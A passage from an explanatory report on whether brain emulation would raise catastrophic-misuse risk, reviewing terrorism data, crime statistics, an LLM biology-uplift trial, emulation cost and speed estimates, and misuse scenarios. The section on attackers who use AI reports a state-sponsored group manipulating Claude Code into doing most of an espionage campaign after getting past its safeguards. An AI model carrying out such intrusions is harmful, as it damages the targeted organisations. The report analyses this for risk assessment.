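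The proportion of events that became attacks also varied greatly: 27 out of 44 for cults, 70 out of 199 for Islamists and 2 out of 22 for the right wing. This may reflect differences in skill, ambition or police attention, or in how readily newspapers report a plot that came to nothing. The database draws only on public sources, so it misses any plot a government kept secret.

The database also misses people who wanted to kill many others but chose guns or ordinary explosives. Someone who considers a biological weapon, sees that it will probably fail and buys a rifle instead has chosen rationally. His absence from the database reflects his limited ability to use a biological weapon, even though he never tried to use one. Binder calls for more research on why attackers choose the weapons they do.

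Organisation also seems to matter, since a group with territory, money and time can evidently acquire abilities that a lone plotter can't. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during active insurgencies, in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria. Binder notes that insurgent groups often have more resources and a more stable base than terrorist groups, and that their chemical weapons have become more sophisticated over the past forty years.

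Bostrom's guess that more than 8,000 living people would act in ways that destroy civilisation is hard to compare with 593 events over 35 years, many of which had much narrower aims. If he is right, nearly all of these people have never begun a plan that became publicly known. They might have seen that they would fail, as the limitation claim implies. Or there may be far fewer of them than he thinks.

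### Whether dangerous people are less able

The danger is smaller if people who want to do harm tend to be less capable than others, and researchers can use crime statistics to check whether they are.

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, linked Swedish government registers for 700,514 men born in Sweden from 1961 to 1975. Military service was compulsory, so nearly all of the men had taken an intelligence test at about age 18. Scores ranged from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The researchers compared these scores with convictions for violent crime between 1973 and 2009.

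In the large group of brothers for which averages are reported, men with no violent conviction scored 5.2 on average and men with at least one scored 3.8. Men convicted of homicide averaged 3.6, and those convicted of threats averaged 3.4. The rate of conviction fell at every step up the scale. Income, growing up with a single mother and the size of the home town explained very little of this pattern.

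To allow for family influences that such measures miss, Frisell and colleagues compared brothers with each other. Full brothers usually share parents, a home and a neighbourhood, so none of these can explain why one has a conviction and the other does not. The link between low scores and violence was weaker in these comparisons. The coefficient in their model was −0.19 per test point across all full brothers, but −0.10 when each man was compared with his own brother. If 5 per cent of men with an average score had a conviction, a coefficient of −0.19 would imply a rate of about 2 per cent for men two points above average and about 10 per cent for men two points below. With −0.10, the rates would be about 3 and 7 per cent.

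Some of this weakening comes from errors in the test, which have a larger effect when researchers compare similar people. Frisell and colleagues calculated that these errors were unlikely to explain all of it, so something brothers share, perhaps their upbringing, must also contribute. They concluded that childhood environment does not explain most of the link, but they could not show that low ability causes violence. Inherited impulsiveness, for example, might lead to both low scores and crime.

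A modest difference in average scores becomes a much larger relative difference near the top of the scale. If the scores follow bell curves with the averages and spreads that Frisell and colleagues report, about 4 per cent of unconvicted men would have the highest score, compared with well under 1 per cent of convicted men. Very able violent offenders would be far rarer than if ability and violence were unrelated, but a group of 700,000 men might still include a couple of hundred.

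The researchers counted convictions, and they note that less able offenders may be easier to catch and may do worse under questioning. A clever poisoner whom nobody suspects would have no conviction in the registers. Most of the offences also needed little planning, such as assault and threats. A man who punches a stranger outside a bar has shown poor self-control, which would make him bad at the years of patient work that a catastrophe is likely to require.

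The statistics somewhat support Harris's view that better thinking reduces wrongdoing. But they would be weak evidence about how an emulation would behave if its owners had only sped it up, since a faster mind is not necessarily more intelligent or self-controlled.

Studies of violent political movements suggest the opposite. Gambetta and Hertog's *Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals?* (2009) found that people with an engineering education were three to four times as common among violent Islamists as one would expect from the share of engineers among university students in Islamic countries. Carnegie Endowment's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), a summary of a talk by Hertog, reports that about 44 per cent of the group members whose subject of study he knew had a background in engineering. For comparison, IMechE, a British professional body for engineers, says 16.2 per cent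 of students in general choose engineering. Members of radical Islamist groups in the Muslim world were also about four times as likely as the general population to have had a higher education.

The research found no evidence that the groups have so many engineers because they need technical skills, such as bomb-making. Gambetta and Hertog favour a combination of two other causes. Engineers in the Islamic world often feel that society has denied them the position their education had promised, and engineering may attract people with a certain mindset. If it does, the same trait leads some people towards both extremism and a technical education, so the wish to do harm and the ability to do it could rise together although neither causes the other.

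The pattern depends on the ideology. Gambetta and Hertog's working paper *Engineers of Jihad* reported that engineers were virtually absent from violent left-wing groups and were present on the far right without being over-represented. In a later interview with Good Authority, a political science publication, the two described a significant presence of engineers on the far right in Germany, Russia and the United States. Their samples include only people whose education they could trace, and such people may be more prominent than the average member. An engineering degree is also a poor guide to the skills that large-scale killing requires, since a civil engineer, for example, has no particular advantage in working with bacteria.

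People who want to commit ordinary violence therefore tend to be less able, but this link may disappear or reverse among people with an extreme ideology. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies in which higher intelligence went with more violence among people with psychopathic personalities. They doubt that this affects the general pattern, but people who would destroy a civilisation are exceptions to it. Nobody has a large enough sample of such people to measure the link. Aum's inner circle, which included a doctor and a virologist, gives no reason to assume that they would be incapable.

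Emulation would also change who has the relevant abilities. Builders would probably copy accomplished people, and anyone who stole or misused the copies would have those people's skills without having to learn them.

### Whether instructions are enough

Aum's failure suggests that knowledge alone is not enough for biological work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in a trial of how much language models help beginners in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

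The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and let them try as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial started, the researchers publicly registered the completion of three of the tasks, which they called the core sequence, as the main measure of success.

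Only four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with language models also finished this task about six days earlier on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

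Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. This post-hoc analysis deserves less weight than a planned one because they chose it after seeing how the trial went. They estimated the uplift, meaning the increase in ability from a tool or assistance, at about 1.4 times for a typical task. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect might have been anything from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase to more than two and a half times. They estimated a probability of about 86 per cent that language models helped at all.

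The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without language models and 40.4 per cent with them, but both turned out far lower. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result for the core sequence is therefore weak evidence about the exact size of the uplift, though it is much clearer that the work is difficult in general.

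This difficulty supports the limitation claim because the trial removed the other restraints. The participants wanted to succeed, and the researchers paid them, gave them a fully equipped laboratory and let them work undisturbed. But 144 of the 153 failed to complete the core sequence, probably in part because they lacked hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. Lacking these skills would hold back a malicious beginner just as much as a well-meaning one.

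A lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. The language models often gave wrong answers in a task that involved choosing materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Forty per cent of the people with access to the models never uploaded a picture for them to examine, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Growing cells had seemed likely to depend heavily on skills learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants taught themselves to do it. The need for hands-on skill is still a real barrier, but in places it is lower than experts had assumed.

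Nine successes in 153 is one person in 17, a far higher proportion than the 1 in 10,000 in the earlier model, so the result may also seem less reassuring for a large population. But those who succeeded were still a long way from being able to cause a catastrophe. The researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and separated steps that a real project would have to combine. They caution that the results do not show that participants could complete a whole project on their own.

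The trial used models that were old by October 2026, which limits how far its results apply to current ones. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in August 2025. Hong and colleagues point to newer systems with special training in biology that make fewer of the errors they saw, and they expect people to get better at using such tools. They warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. The finding most likely to last is that reading instructions and carrying them out are separate abilities, although software that guides a beginner through the physical steps or runs laboratory equipment could narrow the gap.

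Each participant had at most 156 hours in the laboratory. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human brain could study for that long in under ten minutes, though cells in a dish would grow no faster. A faithful copy of an experienced biologist would also have her tacit knowledge, which a language model lacks. If tacit knowledge is the scarcest requirement, copying one expert could spread it as no book or chatbot can. The remaining limit would be the quality of the robot or human assistant that did the physical work.

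### Attackers who use AI

AI might be expected to help attackers more with breaking into computers, because that involves no laboratory work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports one case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 it noticed suspicious activity, which it later attributed with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a trade press article, the attackers manipulated the programming tool Claude Code into doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the intrusions. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

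If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, provided that their own time was the main limit. Copying people would have a similar effect, since a spy agency with one good hacker could have many if it could emulate her. The campaign shows how AI can multiply an ability that someone already has. It doesn't show that AI can turn beginners into capable attackers, because a state-sponsored group probably had skilled people from the start. The Hong trial measured how far AI can create an ability in people who lack it.

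The case is also a partial success for restraint by other people. The attackers depended on a company that could observe how they used its product, and Anthropic has a team that looks for misuse. Anthropic says it disrupted the campaign, but only after the attackers had got past its safeguards, and it would not have seen the same work done on computers they controlled. The owner of a private emulation might likewise have no supplier who could observe how she used it.

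The account comes from the company whose product the attackers used, and it covers one campaign that the company detected. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say what the attackers would have achieved without Claude. Espionage can be damaging, but it is far from a catastrophe in the sense used here.

Anthropic published a further report, *Countering misuse of AI*, on 1 September 2026. The report's entry in Malpedia, a public catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 of Anthropic's labels for groups of attackers. The entry for the espionage report lists one, but that report covered a single campaign, so the difference isn't evidence of a 37-fold rise. A list of attackers can show that many people try to misuse AI, but measuring uplift requires comparing people who use AI with similar people who work without it, as the Hong trial did.

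In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its own tests suggested AI systems' computer security abilities were doubling every six months. However, test scores don't measure how much damage an attacker could do. Defenders can use the same systems, which Anthropic describes as useful for both good and ill.

### Which restraint the evidence supports

Lack of ability has the strongest support as a restraint, mainly because researchers can observe people in Aum and the Hong trial who were willing to try and whom others mostly left alone. There is little evidence that good judgement restrains people who already want mass killing, and in Aum's case better judgement would have made things worse. The evidence on how many people want to do such harm is thinner. None of these studies counts the people who would cause a catastrophe if they could, and that count is needed to tell whether the world is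 protected by people's inability to do great harm or by their not wanting to.

| Evidence | Restraint it mainly supports | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo (Yuki and colleagues, Bleek) | Lack of ability, with some help from other people | One very unusual group |
| Attempts since 1990 (Binder) | Lack of ability or other people | Police action and abandoned plots are hard to separate |
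| Swedish conscripts (Frisell and colleagues) | Lack of the wish, or good judgement, among able people | Covers convictions for ordinary violence |
| Engineers among extremists (Gambetta and Hertog) | None, and it weakens the case that educated people lack the wish | A degree is not skill with weapons |
| Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | Lack of ability | Few successes, simplified tasks and models from mid-2025 |
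| Espionage campaign (Anthropic) | Other people | A company's account of one campaign it detected |

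## Engineering measurements and forecasts: how fast, how costly and how soon

Limited ability is the restraint on dangerous action with the best evidence behind it, so the danger from emulation depends largely on how much ability it would add, and how soon. Writers on the subject have often assumed that emulated people would think 1,000 times faster than biological humans. Nobody can measure an emulated person's speed yet, but neuroscientists have completely mapped a few small brains and run simplified networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Their measurements allow rough estimates of speed and cost.

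### What researchers have mapped and modelled

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field one organism at a time. It estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Much of that work goes into connectomes, maps of all the connections between an animal's neurons.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work, and have since mapped about ten individual worms. Yet nobody has faithfully emulated one. A connectome shows which neurons touch but not how strongly or in what way one affects another, so modellers also need recordings of living worms. The best recordings capture about half the neurons, for minutes at a time, because a crawling worm bends and twists too fast for software to follow each cell.

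The wiring can also be a misleading guide to how signals travel. Researchers used light to stimulate single neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the connectome did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. The best worm models can crawl in a realistic zigzag. Another kind of model, trained on recordings of 284 worms, could predict a worm's neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead.

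The adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and researchers have complete connectomes for both sexes. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used one of these connectomes to build a model of the whole brain. When they fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, the resulting activity resembled recordings from real flies reasonably well. But according to Asimov Press, the group silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere with feeding, and the model could not fly, learn, socialise or sing.

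To link wiring to activity, researchers recorded 70,000 of the about 100,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva during behavioural tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain. Such paired data are very rare, and they let modellers test whether they can work out what a neuron does from its shape and connections. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and correcting the connectome has taken the most labour.

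Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains in detail. The largest map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. The largest human sample is about the same size, which is only 0.00007 per cent of the much larger human brain. Software found about 16,000 cells in the human sample, and experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct its tracing of each neuron. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours. A newer program from Google Research cuts this labour by a factor of about 80, but the nearly 4 billion hours left would still occupy about 2 million people for a year.

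| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Modelling so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system, several times | Crawling and simple sensing |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | Some eye movements and swimming responses |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain, both sexes | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2 per cent | Parts of the cortex, up to 230,000 neurons |
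| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007 per cent | Whole-brain networks with estimated wiring |

The human entry in the last column refers to a simulation of 86 billion neurons that a team at Fudan University in China ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI. The team had no human connectome, so they estimated the connections from scans of one researcher's brain, which were far too coarse to show single cells. They then adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain scans taken while people looked at pictures. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. It shows that computers can handle a network of this size, but the network did not copy the researcher's brain closely enough to reproduce his motives.

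Better microscopes may eventually supply a human connectome, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a living human brain will never be possible. Builders would therefore have to use dead tissue to infer how most neurons behave. In one part of the mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength, which is some evidence that this can work. But nobody has shown that structure alone is enough for a whole brain, even a worm's.

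### A virtual fly and the word "upload"

In March 2026, Eon Systems presented a virtual fruit fly and called it an upload. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports emulation research, was among those who rejected the word. The 2025 survey discloses that Philip Shiu, who co-wrote it, holds shares in Eon.

The dispute is partly about how much a virtual fly's movements can prove about its modelled brain. Someone watching the fly walk can't tell how much of the walking comes from the modelled brain and how much from the software that moves its legs. A better test would be to disturb the same neurons in the model and in a living fly and compare the results.

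"Upload" also suggests a particular individual. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a more modest term, "minimal brain emulation", for a model that meets the lowest standard it accepts. Such a model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, distinguish types of cell and keep pace with the firing of real neurons. Each neuron can be a single point with no internal structure. A model could meet this standard and still behave quite unlike the animal, because the standard only specifies the kind of model.

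The list also omits learning, so a model could qualify as a minimal emulation even if it could never remember anything new. This hardly matters for a fly that performs one act of grooming, but the hope that emulations would inherit a trusted person's motives depends on the copy continuing to behave like that person for months.

### The missing learning rules

Most brain models keep connection strengths fixed, which leaves out the learning rules. Zanichelli and colleagues left long-term changes out of their estimates of computing needs and note that the resulting emulations could not form new memories.

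The brain changes on several timescales. Neurons respond to one another within milliseconds, and neuroscientists have known the basic equations for this since the 1950s. Synapses also weaken or strengthen for up to a few seconds after heavy use, and fairly simple models reproduce this well. Changes that last for hours or longer are harder to model, as are the growth and loss of whole connections over days and weeks.

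Neuroscientists have some rules for how synapses change during learning. One well-known rule says that a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires a few hundredths of a second before the receiving neuron, and weaker if the order is reversed. This makes sense as a way of learning what causes what. But the rule fails when neurons fire in rapid bursts or at different rates, so modellers have added more complicated versions. These reproduce what happens when a slice of brain is stimulated in a dish, but nobody knows whether they also hold for the irregular brain activity of a person in everyday life.

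Testing this is hard because the microscopes that show individual synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't return a few hours later to see how a synapse has changed. They can follow cells in a dish for longer, but those cells lack the hormones, sleep and surroundings that affect learning in an animal.

One way around the problem would be to grow many neurons of each type, stimulate them in different ways, and stop each one at a different moment to examine it. In 2026 a contributor to an online forum about AI risk published a rough estimate of the cost. The contributor disclosed that a language model had helped with the text and had written most of the appendices, so the figures need checking. At $30 to $100 per measurement, plus equipment, a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows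 which of these is closer to the number of measurements needed. The neurons also take one to three months to mature, regardless of funding.

Much of this work might need doing only once, unlike scanning, which must be repeated for each person. People's brains probably differ more in their wiring than in their learning rules, so the same rules, with some adjustment for a person's genes, could serve for many emulations. But if builders got the rules slightly wrong, every emulation would have the same error, and the effect might resemble that of a drug taken for years. The builders might not notice at first, because the error could take a month to appear, too long for an hour-long test to reveal it.

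### What one emulation would cost to run

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimates that emulating a human brain would take anywhere from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations a second, depending on the level of detail, and far more if the model had to follow single molecules. Any single estimate is therefore a guess about the level of detail as well as about computers.

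Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two cases. In the simpler one, each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. In the more detailed one, a neuron has five connected compartments with equations for the electric currents through its membrane, and its synapses tire with use and recover. The project's published figures for the detailed case give a total as follows:

neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million operations a second ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷

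synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 operations a second ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and synapses account for 98 per cent of it. In their web edition, Zanichelli and colleagues give a similar figure of 10¹⁹ for a human brain and estimate that it would need 1 to 3 petabytes (1 to 3 million gigabytes) of memory.

The forum contributor converted these requirements into a number of H100s, Nvidia's AI chips. An H100 can do about 67 trillion operations a second on this kind of work, so the emulation would need more than 200,000 of them if it recalculated every synapse at every step. Most of those calculations would be wasted, because a typical neuron fires only a few times a second and its synapses do little in between. Programmers can avoid this waste with an event-driven design, which updates a synapse only when a signal arrives.

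Memory then becomes the main constraint, since the computer must store each synapse's state even when the synapse is inactive. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing 1 petabyte would take 12,500 chips and storing 3 petabytes would take 37,500. The forum contributor gives almost the same range, 10,000 to 40,000, with a central figure of 20,000. Asimov Press also gives 20,000 chips for a human brain. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, an emulation on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year running continuously. That is 200 times what the contributor supposed a senior professional costs.

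These figures all start from the same survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Some of the assumptions are also optimistic. The calculation uses 170 trillion synapses, but the best count behind that number, 164 trillion, covers only the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report estimates of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. At the top of that range, an emulation would need nearly six times as many chips.

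Learning would also add to the cost. The forum contributor expected it to roughly double the memory needed for each synapse. The central estimate of 20,000 chips depends on storing numbers less precisely and deleting many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works after such deletions. Without the deletions, the estimate is about 40,000 chips and $80,000 an hour.

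Other factors lower the cost. A newer Nvidia chip, the Blackwell Ultra, holds 288 gigabytes, so between 3,500 and 10,500 of them could store 1 to 3 petabytes, although each costs more than an H100. Engineers might also train an ordinary neural network to imitate the emulation at a fraction of the cost. One often-cited estimate is that the brain's useful work requires 10¹⁵ operations a second, several hundred times fewer than the event-driven emulation would use. But it would be hard to check that the imitation still thought like the original after a year, and an imitation that matches only behaviour is a simulation, not an emulation.

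Nobody expects an emulation soon, so today's prices will not apply. In 2004 the Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer, had 10 terabytes of memory. Twenty years later El Capitan had 5.4 petabytes, about 540 times as much and enough to hold one emulation. If the next twenty years brought a similar increase, one machine could hold several hundred. Cost is therefore a strong restraint on copying only if emulation comes early, and a late arrival would make a hardware overhang more likely.

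### Why speed is limited

Adding computers makes it easy to run more emulations, but it does much less to make one emulation faster. Each step of a simulation depends on the result of the previous step, so the steps have to run in order. Models usually advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so one second of experience takes 10,000 steps. To run at N times real time, the computer has to finish each step in 100/N microseconds (millionths of a second).

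If 20,000 chips share the work, each simulates about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them with the detailed model. The chips must also exchange signals before they can all go on to the next step, since a neuron on one chip may connect to neurons on thousands of other chips.

| Speed-up | Time for each step | Time for a year of experience | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
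| 1 | 100 microseconds | 1 year | Memory and cost |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 73 days | About 9 microseconds left for signals between chips |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | 37 days | Updating the neurons alone takes 11 microseconds |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 3.7 days | One message between chips and its reply take about this long |
| 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 8.8 hours | Light travels only 30 metres |

The forum contributor concluded that an early emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. The Fudan simulation, which used simpler neurons, would have to run more than 300 times faster to reach that speed.

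Several arguments change at this speed. Five emulated plotters would need 73 days for a year of planning instead of nine hours, so the police would have a reasonable chance of noticing. An emulation would experience a 40-hour working week during an eight-hour day. Salamon's careful project, four years ahead of its rivals, would gain 20 years of thinking time instead of 4,000. The limit would restrain attackers and defenders alike, but it would hurt a thief less than a plan that relies on finishing centuries of safety research during a short lead.

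This limit is specific to one kind of model on one kind of hardware, though. Ten times as many chips could update the neurons in about a tenth of the time, at ten times the cost, but communication between chips would then limit the speed. Programmers could reduce some of that communication. A nerve fibre often takes a millisecond or more to carry a signal to a distant part of the brain, so chips that simulate distant parts don't need to exchange data at every step.

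If simple neuron models were good enough, the calculations for each neuron would shrink by a factor of about 100 or more. Neuromorphic chips might also help. They imitate the layout of a brain by keeping memory next to the circuits that use it, which reduces the time spent moving data. Hala Point, a neuromorphic system that Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 such systems to hold as many neurons as a human brain has, but more than 1,300 to hold as many synapses.

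The number of operations a leading chip can do has tripled every two years, while the amount of data that connections between chips can carry has grown by a factor of only 1.4. If this limit on data were the only obstacle, going from a speed-up of 5 to one of 1,000 would take about 30 years at that rate of growth. The delay on each message also matters, and it can't fall below the time light takes to cross the machine.

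The first emulations are therefore unlikely to run 1,000 times faster than a human, though a simpler model or very different hardware may eventually make that possible. Many emulations running at a few times human speed are more plausible than a few running at enormous speed. A hundred skilled emulations with shared aims, working five times as fast as everyone else, would still be formidable, but running them on H100s would cost about $4 million an hour. At first, mostly governments and large companies would be able to misuse emulations in this way.

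### When emulation might arrive

Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 survey, gave his own forecasts in *Building Brains on a Computer*. He thinks a well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, could arrive in three to eight years and would need about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The mouse and human emulations could each cost ten times as much, and he would not be surprised if the mouse took ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

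In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also gave three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish, and "likely a few decades" for a human brain. The institute was reporting on the same survey, which one of its researchers had helped to write, so its figures are not independent confirmation. Schons based his figures on past trends and conversations with dozens of experts, which is better than one person's guess. But he did not poll a defined sample, and people who work on a technology may be too hopeful about it.

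The forecasts are also for a generic human brain, which builders will probably model on combined data from many people. Asimov Press describes copying one person's memories and personality as a further, more speculative step. The hope of copying a trusted person's motives depends on that step.

The expected cost of scanning a human brain depends heavily on the method. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade. Expansion microscopy may be much cheaper. It uses a swelling gel to enlarge brain tissue until the synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. The forum contributor estimated that scanning a human brain this way in a year would take 16,000 fast microscopes, 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers and a few billion dollars. Nobody has tried the method at anything near that scale.

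Most people who have considered the matter expect general AI, which could do most of the intellectual work people do, to arrive before a human emulation. The forum contributor expected general AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, while Schons's optimistic date for emulation is more than 20 years away. If that order is right, artificial minds at least as capable as the first emulated people, and probably far cheaper, would already exist when those people were created. An emulation would then add little to what an attacker could do, and its owners would want it mainly because it was a particular person.

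AI could in turn bring emulation closer. Very capable AI could trace neurons, design experiments and write the software, but it could not make cells mature or chemicals soak into tissue much faster. The forum contributor thought that even then a human emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year, because builders would want to find the learning rules and test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain to scan it. Schons likewise doubts that AI would speed up every stage, since many involve handling fragile tissue and require skills that take years of practice, like those Aum Shinrikyo's biologists had trouble with.

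Emulation might come first if governments halted the development of more capable AI for many years, or if AI progress stalled. Much more money would also help. The field now spends perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, while companies spend hundreds of billions on AI. The forum contributor doubted that small sums would change the order, estimating that $100 million spent before general AI arrived would bring emulation forward by about a week and a half. That estimate depends on guesses about how much early work AI would later make obsolete, and different guesses could reasonably produce a much larger figure.

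### Whether the research is dangerous in itself

Research on emulation could affect safety long before anyone emulates a person. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argued in 2026 that partial brain emulations would contribute to AI development. A company that discovered how the brain learns a new skill from a few examples could use the method in its own AI systems without copying anything that makes people kind or cautious. The Allen Institute, which supports the research, lists AI that learns more efficiently among the potential benefits of emulation.

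A partial emulation can be large without being dangerous. In 2021 researchers in Japan described a simulation of the human cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The model had 68 billion neurons, nearly four-fifths of the number in the whole brain, and the researchers tested it on a reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the view moves. Such a model has no plans or wishes. The worry is about models of the parts that learn and reason, particularly if engineers leave out the parts that produce attachment, fear or guilt.

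AI seems not to have relied much on neuroscience lately. The forum contributor listed 20 important advances in the methods behind modern AI and judged that neuroscience had led directly to two of them, the idea of a neural network and a 1989 design for recognising images. The contributor saw a weak connection to neuroscience in five others and none in the remaining 13. The contributor used this count and figures on research spending to estimate that $100 million for emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.

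Averages of this kind can miss a rare discovery. The contributor also considered a 20 per cent chance per decade that neuroscience would reveal something essential that AI developers had overlooked and advance their work by five years. On average, that would speed up AI by a year every decade, which is a lot, although any one project would be responsible for only a small part of it. The past record also comes from a time when nobody had a working model of a mammal's brain. If AI keeps improving quickly without help from neuroscience, the danger shrinks, because developers will have less to learn from the brain by the time anyone can copy it.

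Benson-Tilsen's other objection is to the hope that emulations will inherit human motives. Where builders lack data, they will probably use machine learning to fill the gaps, adjusting the unknown parts of the model until it behaves correctly in tests. He argues that this would make the result less human. A part adjusted to give the right outputs may work quite differently inside from the part it replaces, which moves the model as a whole from emulation towards simulation.

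Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a language model trained on someone's diary would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions. A brain model with learned parts might likewise invent the original person's scruples where its training data didn't cover them. It could refuse a bribe in every test because the tests resembled the training data, but behave unpredictably once it had a hundred copies of itself and access to a bank. Nobody has data on how a person behaves in that position, so the builders could not train the model for it.

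The strength of this objection depends on how much of the model is learned. Modellers already use machine learning to set values such as how quickly a neuron recovers after firing, while keeping the connections and equations that biologists have measured. This leaves much less room for invention than replacing a whole region would. Tests that disturb particular neurons can also show whether a learned part responds like the real one. Researchers can run these tests on flies and fish now, but they could not run most of them on a living person.

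Steven Byrnes, who works on both neuroscience and AI safety, has defended connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. Such a map would be useful even if no emulation were ever finished. It could show how the older regions deep in the brain produce hunger, fear and concern for others, which might help designers give an artificial mind something like human motives. AI companies have made rapid progress on machine learning without such a map, but they have no comparable substitute for knowing how the brain produces kindness.

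The same map would also show the circuits for learning, and its makers could not easily publish one part and withhold the other. Whether the map helps safety more than AI capabilities therefore depends on which regions researchers map first and who reads the results. A project that started with the regions behind social feelings would give AI developers less help in building more capable systems than one that started with the cortex, where most large mapping projects in mammals have begun.

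## Scenario analyses of misuse: what speed and copying would let an emulation do

Nobody has an emulation to misuse, so the evidence on misuse consists of scenarios. Each starts from the assumption that emulation works at a given speed and cost, then describes what people would do with it. Scenarios can't show how likely a harm is, but they can show which human limits now hinder it and which of those limits emulation would remove.

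### The limits on a human wrongdoer

An engineer who wants to black out the country that imprisoned him has to plan at the speed of human thought, has only one body, and probably needs help. He gets tired, and he will die one day, perhaps in the attempt. Each limit gives other people a chance to stop him or gives him a reason to stop. An emulation of the engineer could escape many of these limits.

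| Human limit | How it restrains the engineer | What would remove it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow thought | Planning takes years, and someone may notice | Speed-up | Machines, deliveries and other people keep their usual pace |
| One body | He can do one job in one place at a time | Copying | Each copy needs a computer, and physical work needs robots or people |
| Helpers who may refuse | An accomplice may back out or tell the police | Copying himself | Copies have his scruples as well as his aims |
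| Fatigue | He makes mistakes, gets bored or calms down | Restoring a rested, determined copy | A restored copy forgets everything since the save |
| Death | Fear of it may deter him, and it would end the plot | Back-ups | The police can seize any back-ups they find |

None of these abilities would supply knowledge the engineer lacks. Wong (2024) points out in *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, an article for the Carboncopies foundation, that a hundred clones of someone who doesn't understand nuclear physics would not suddenly understand it. The clones could divide the subject among themselves, but they would then have to teach one another, as human colleagues do. An attacker who could choose whom to copy would avoid this problem by copying a physicist.

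### Speed-up measured in outside time

How much the engineer gains from thinking faster depends on how long the outside world takes to react.

| Time outside | Time inside at a speed-up of 5 | Time inside at a speed-up of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 5 days | 2.7 years |
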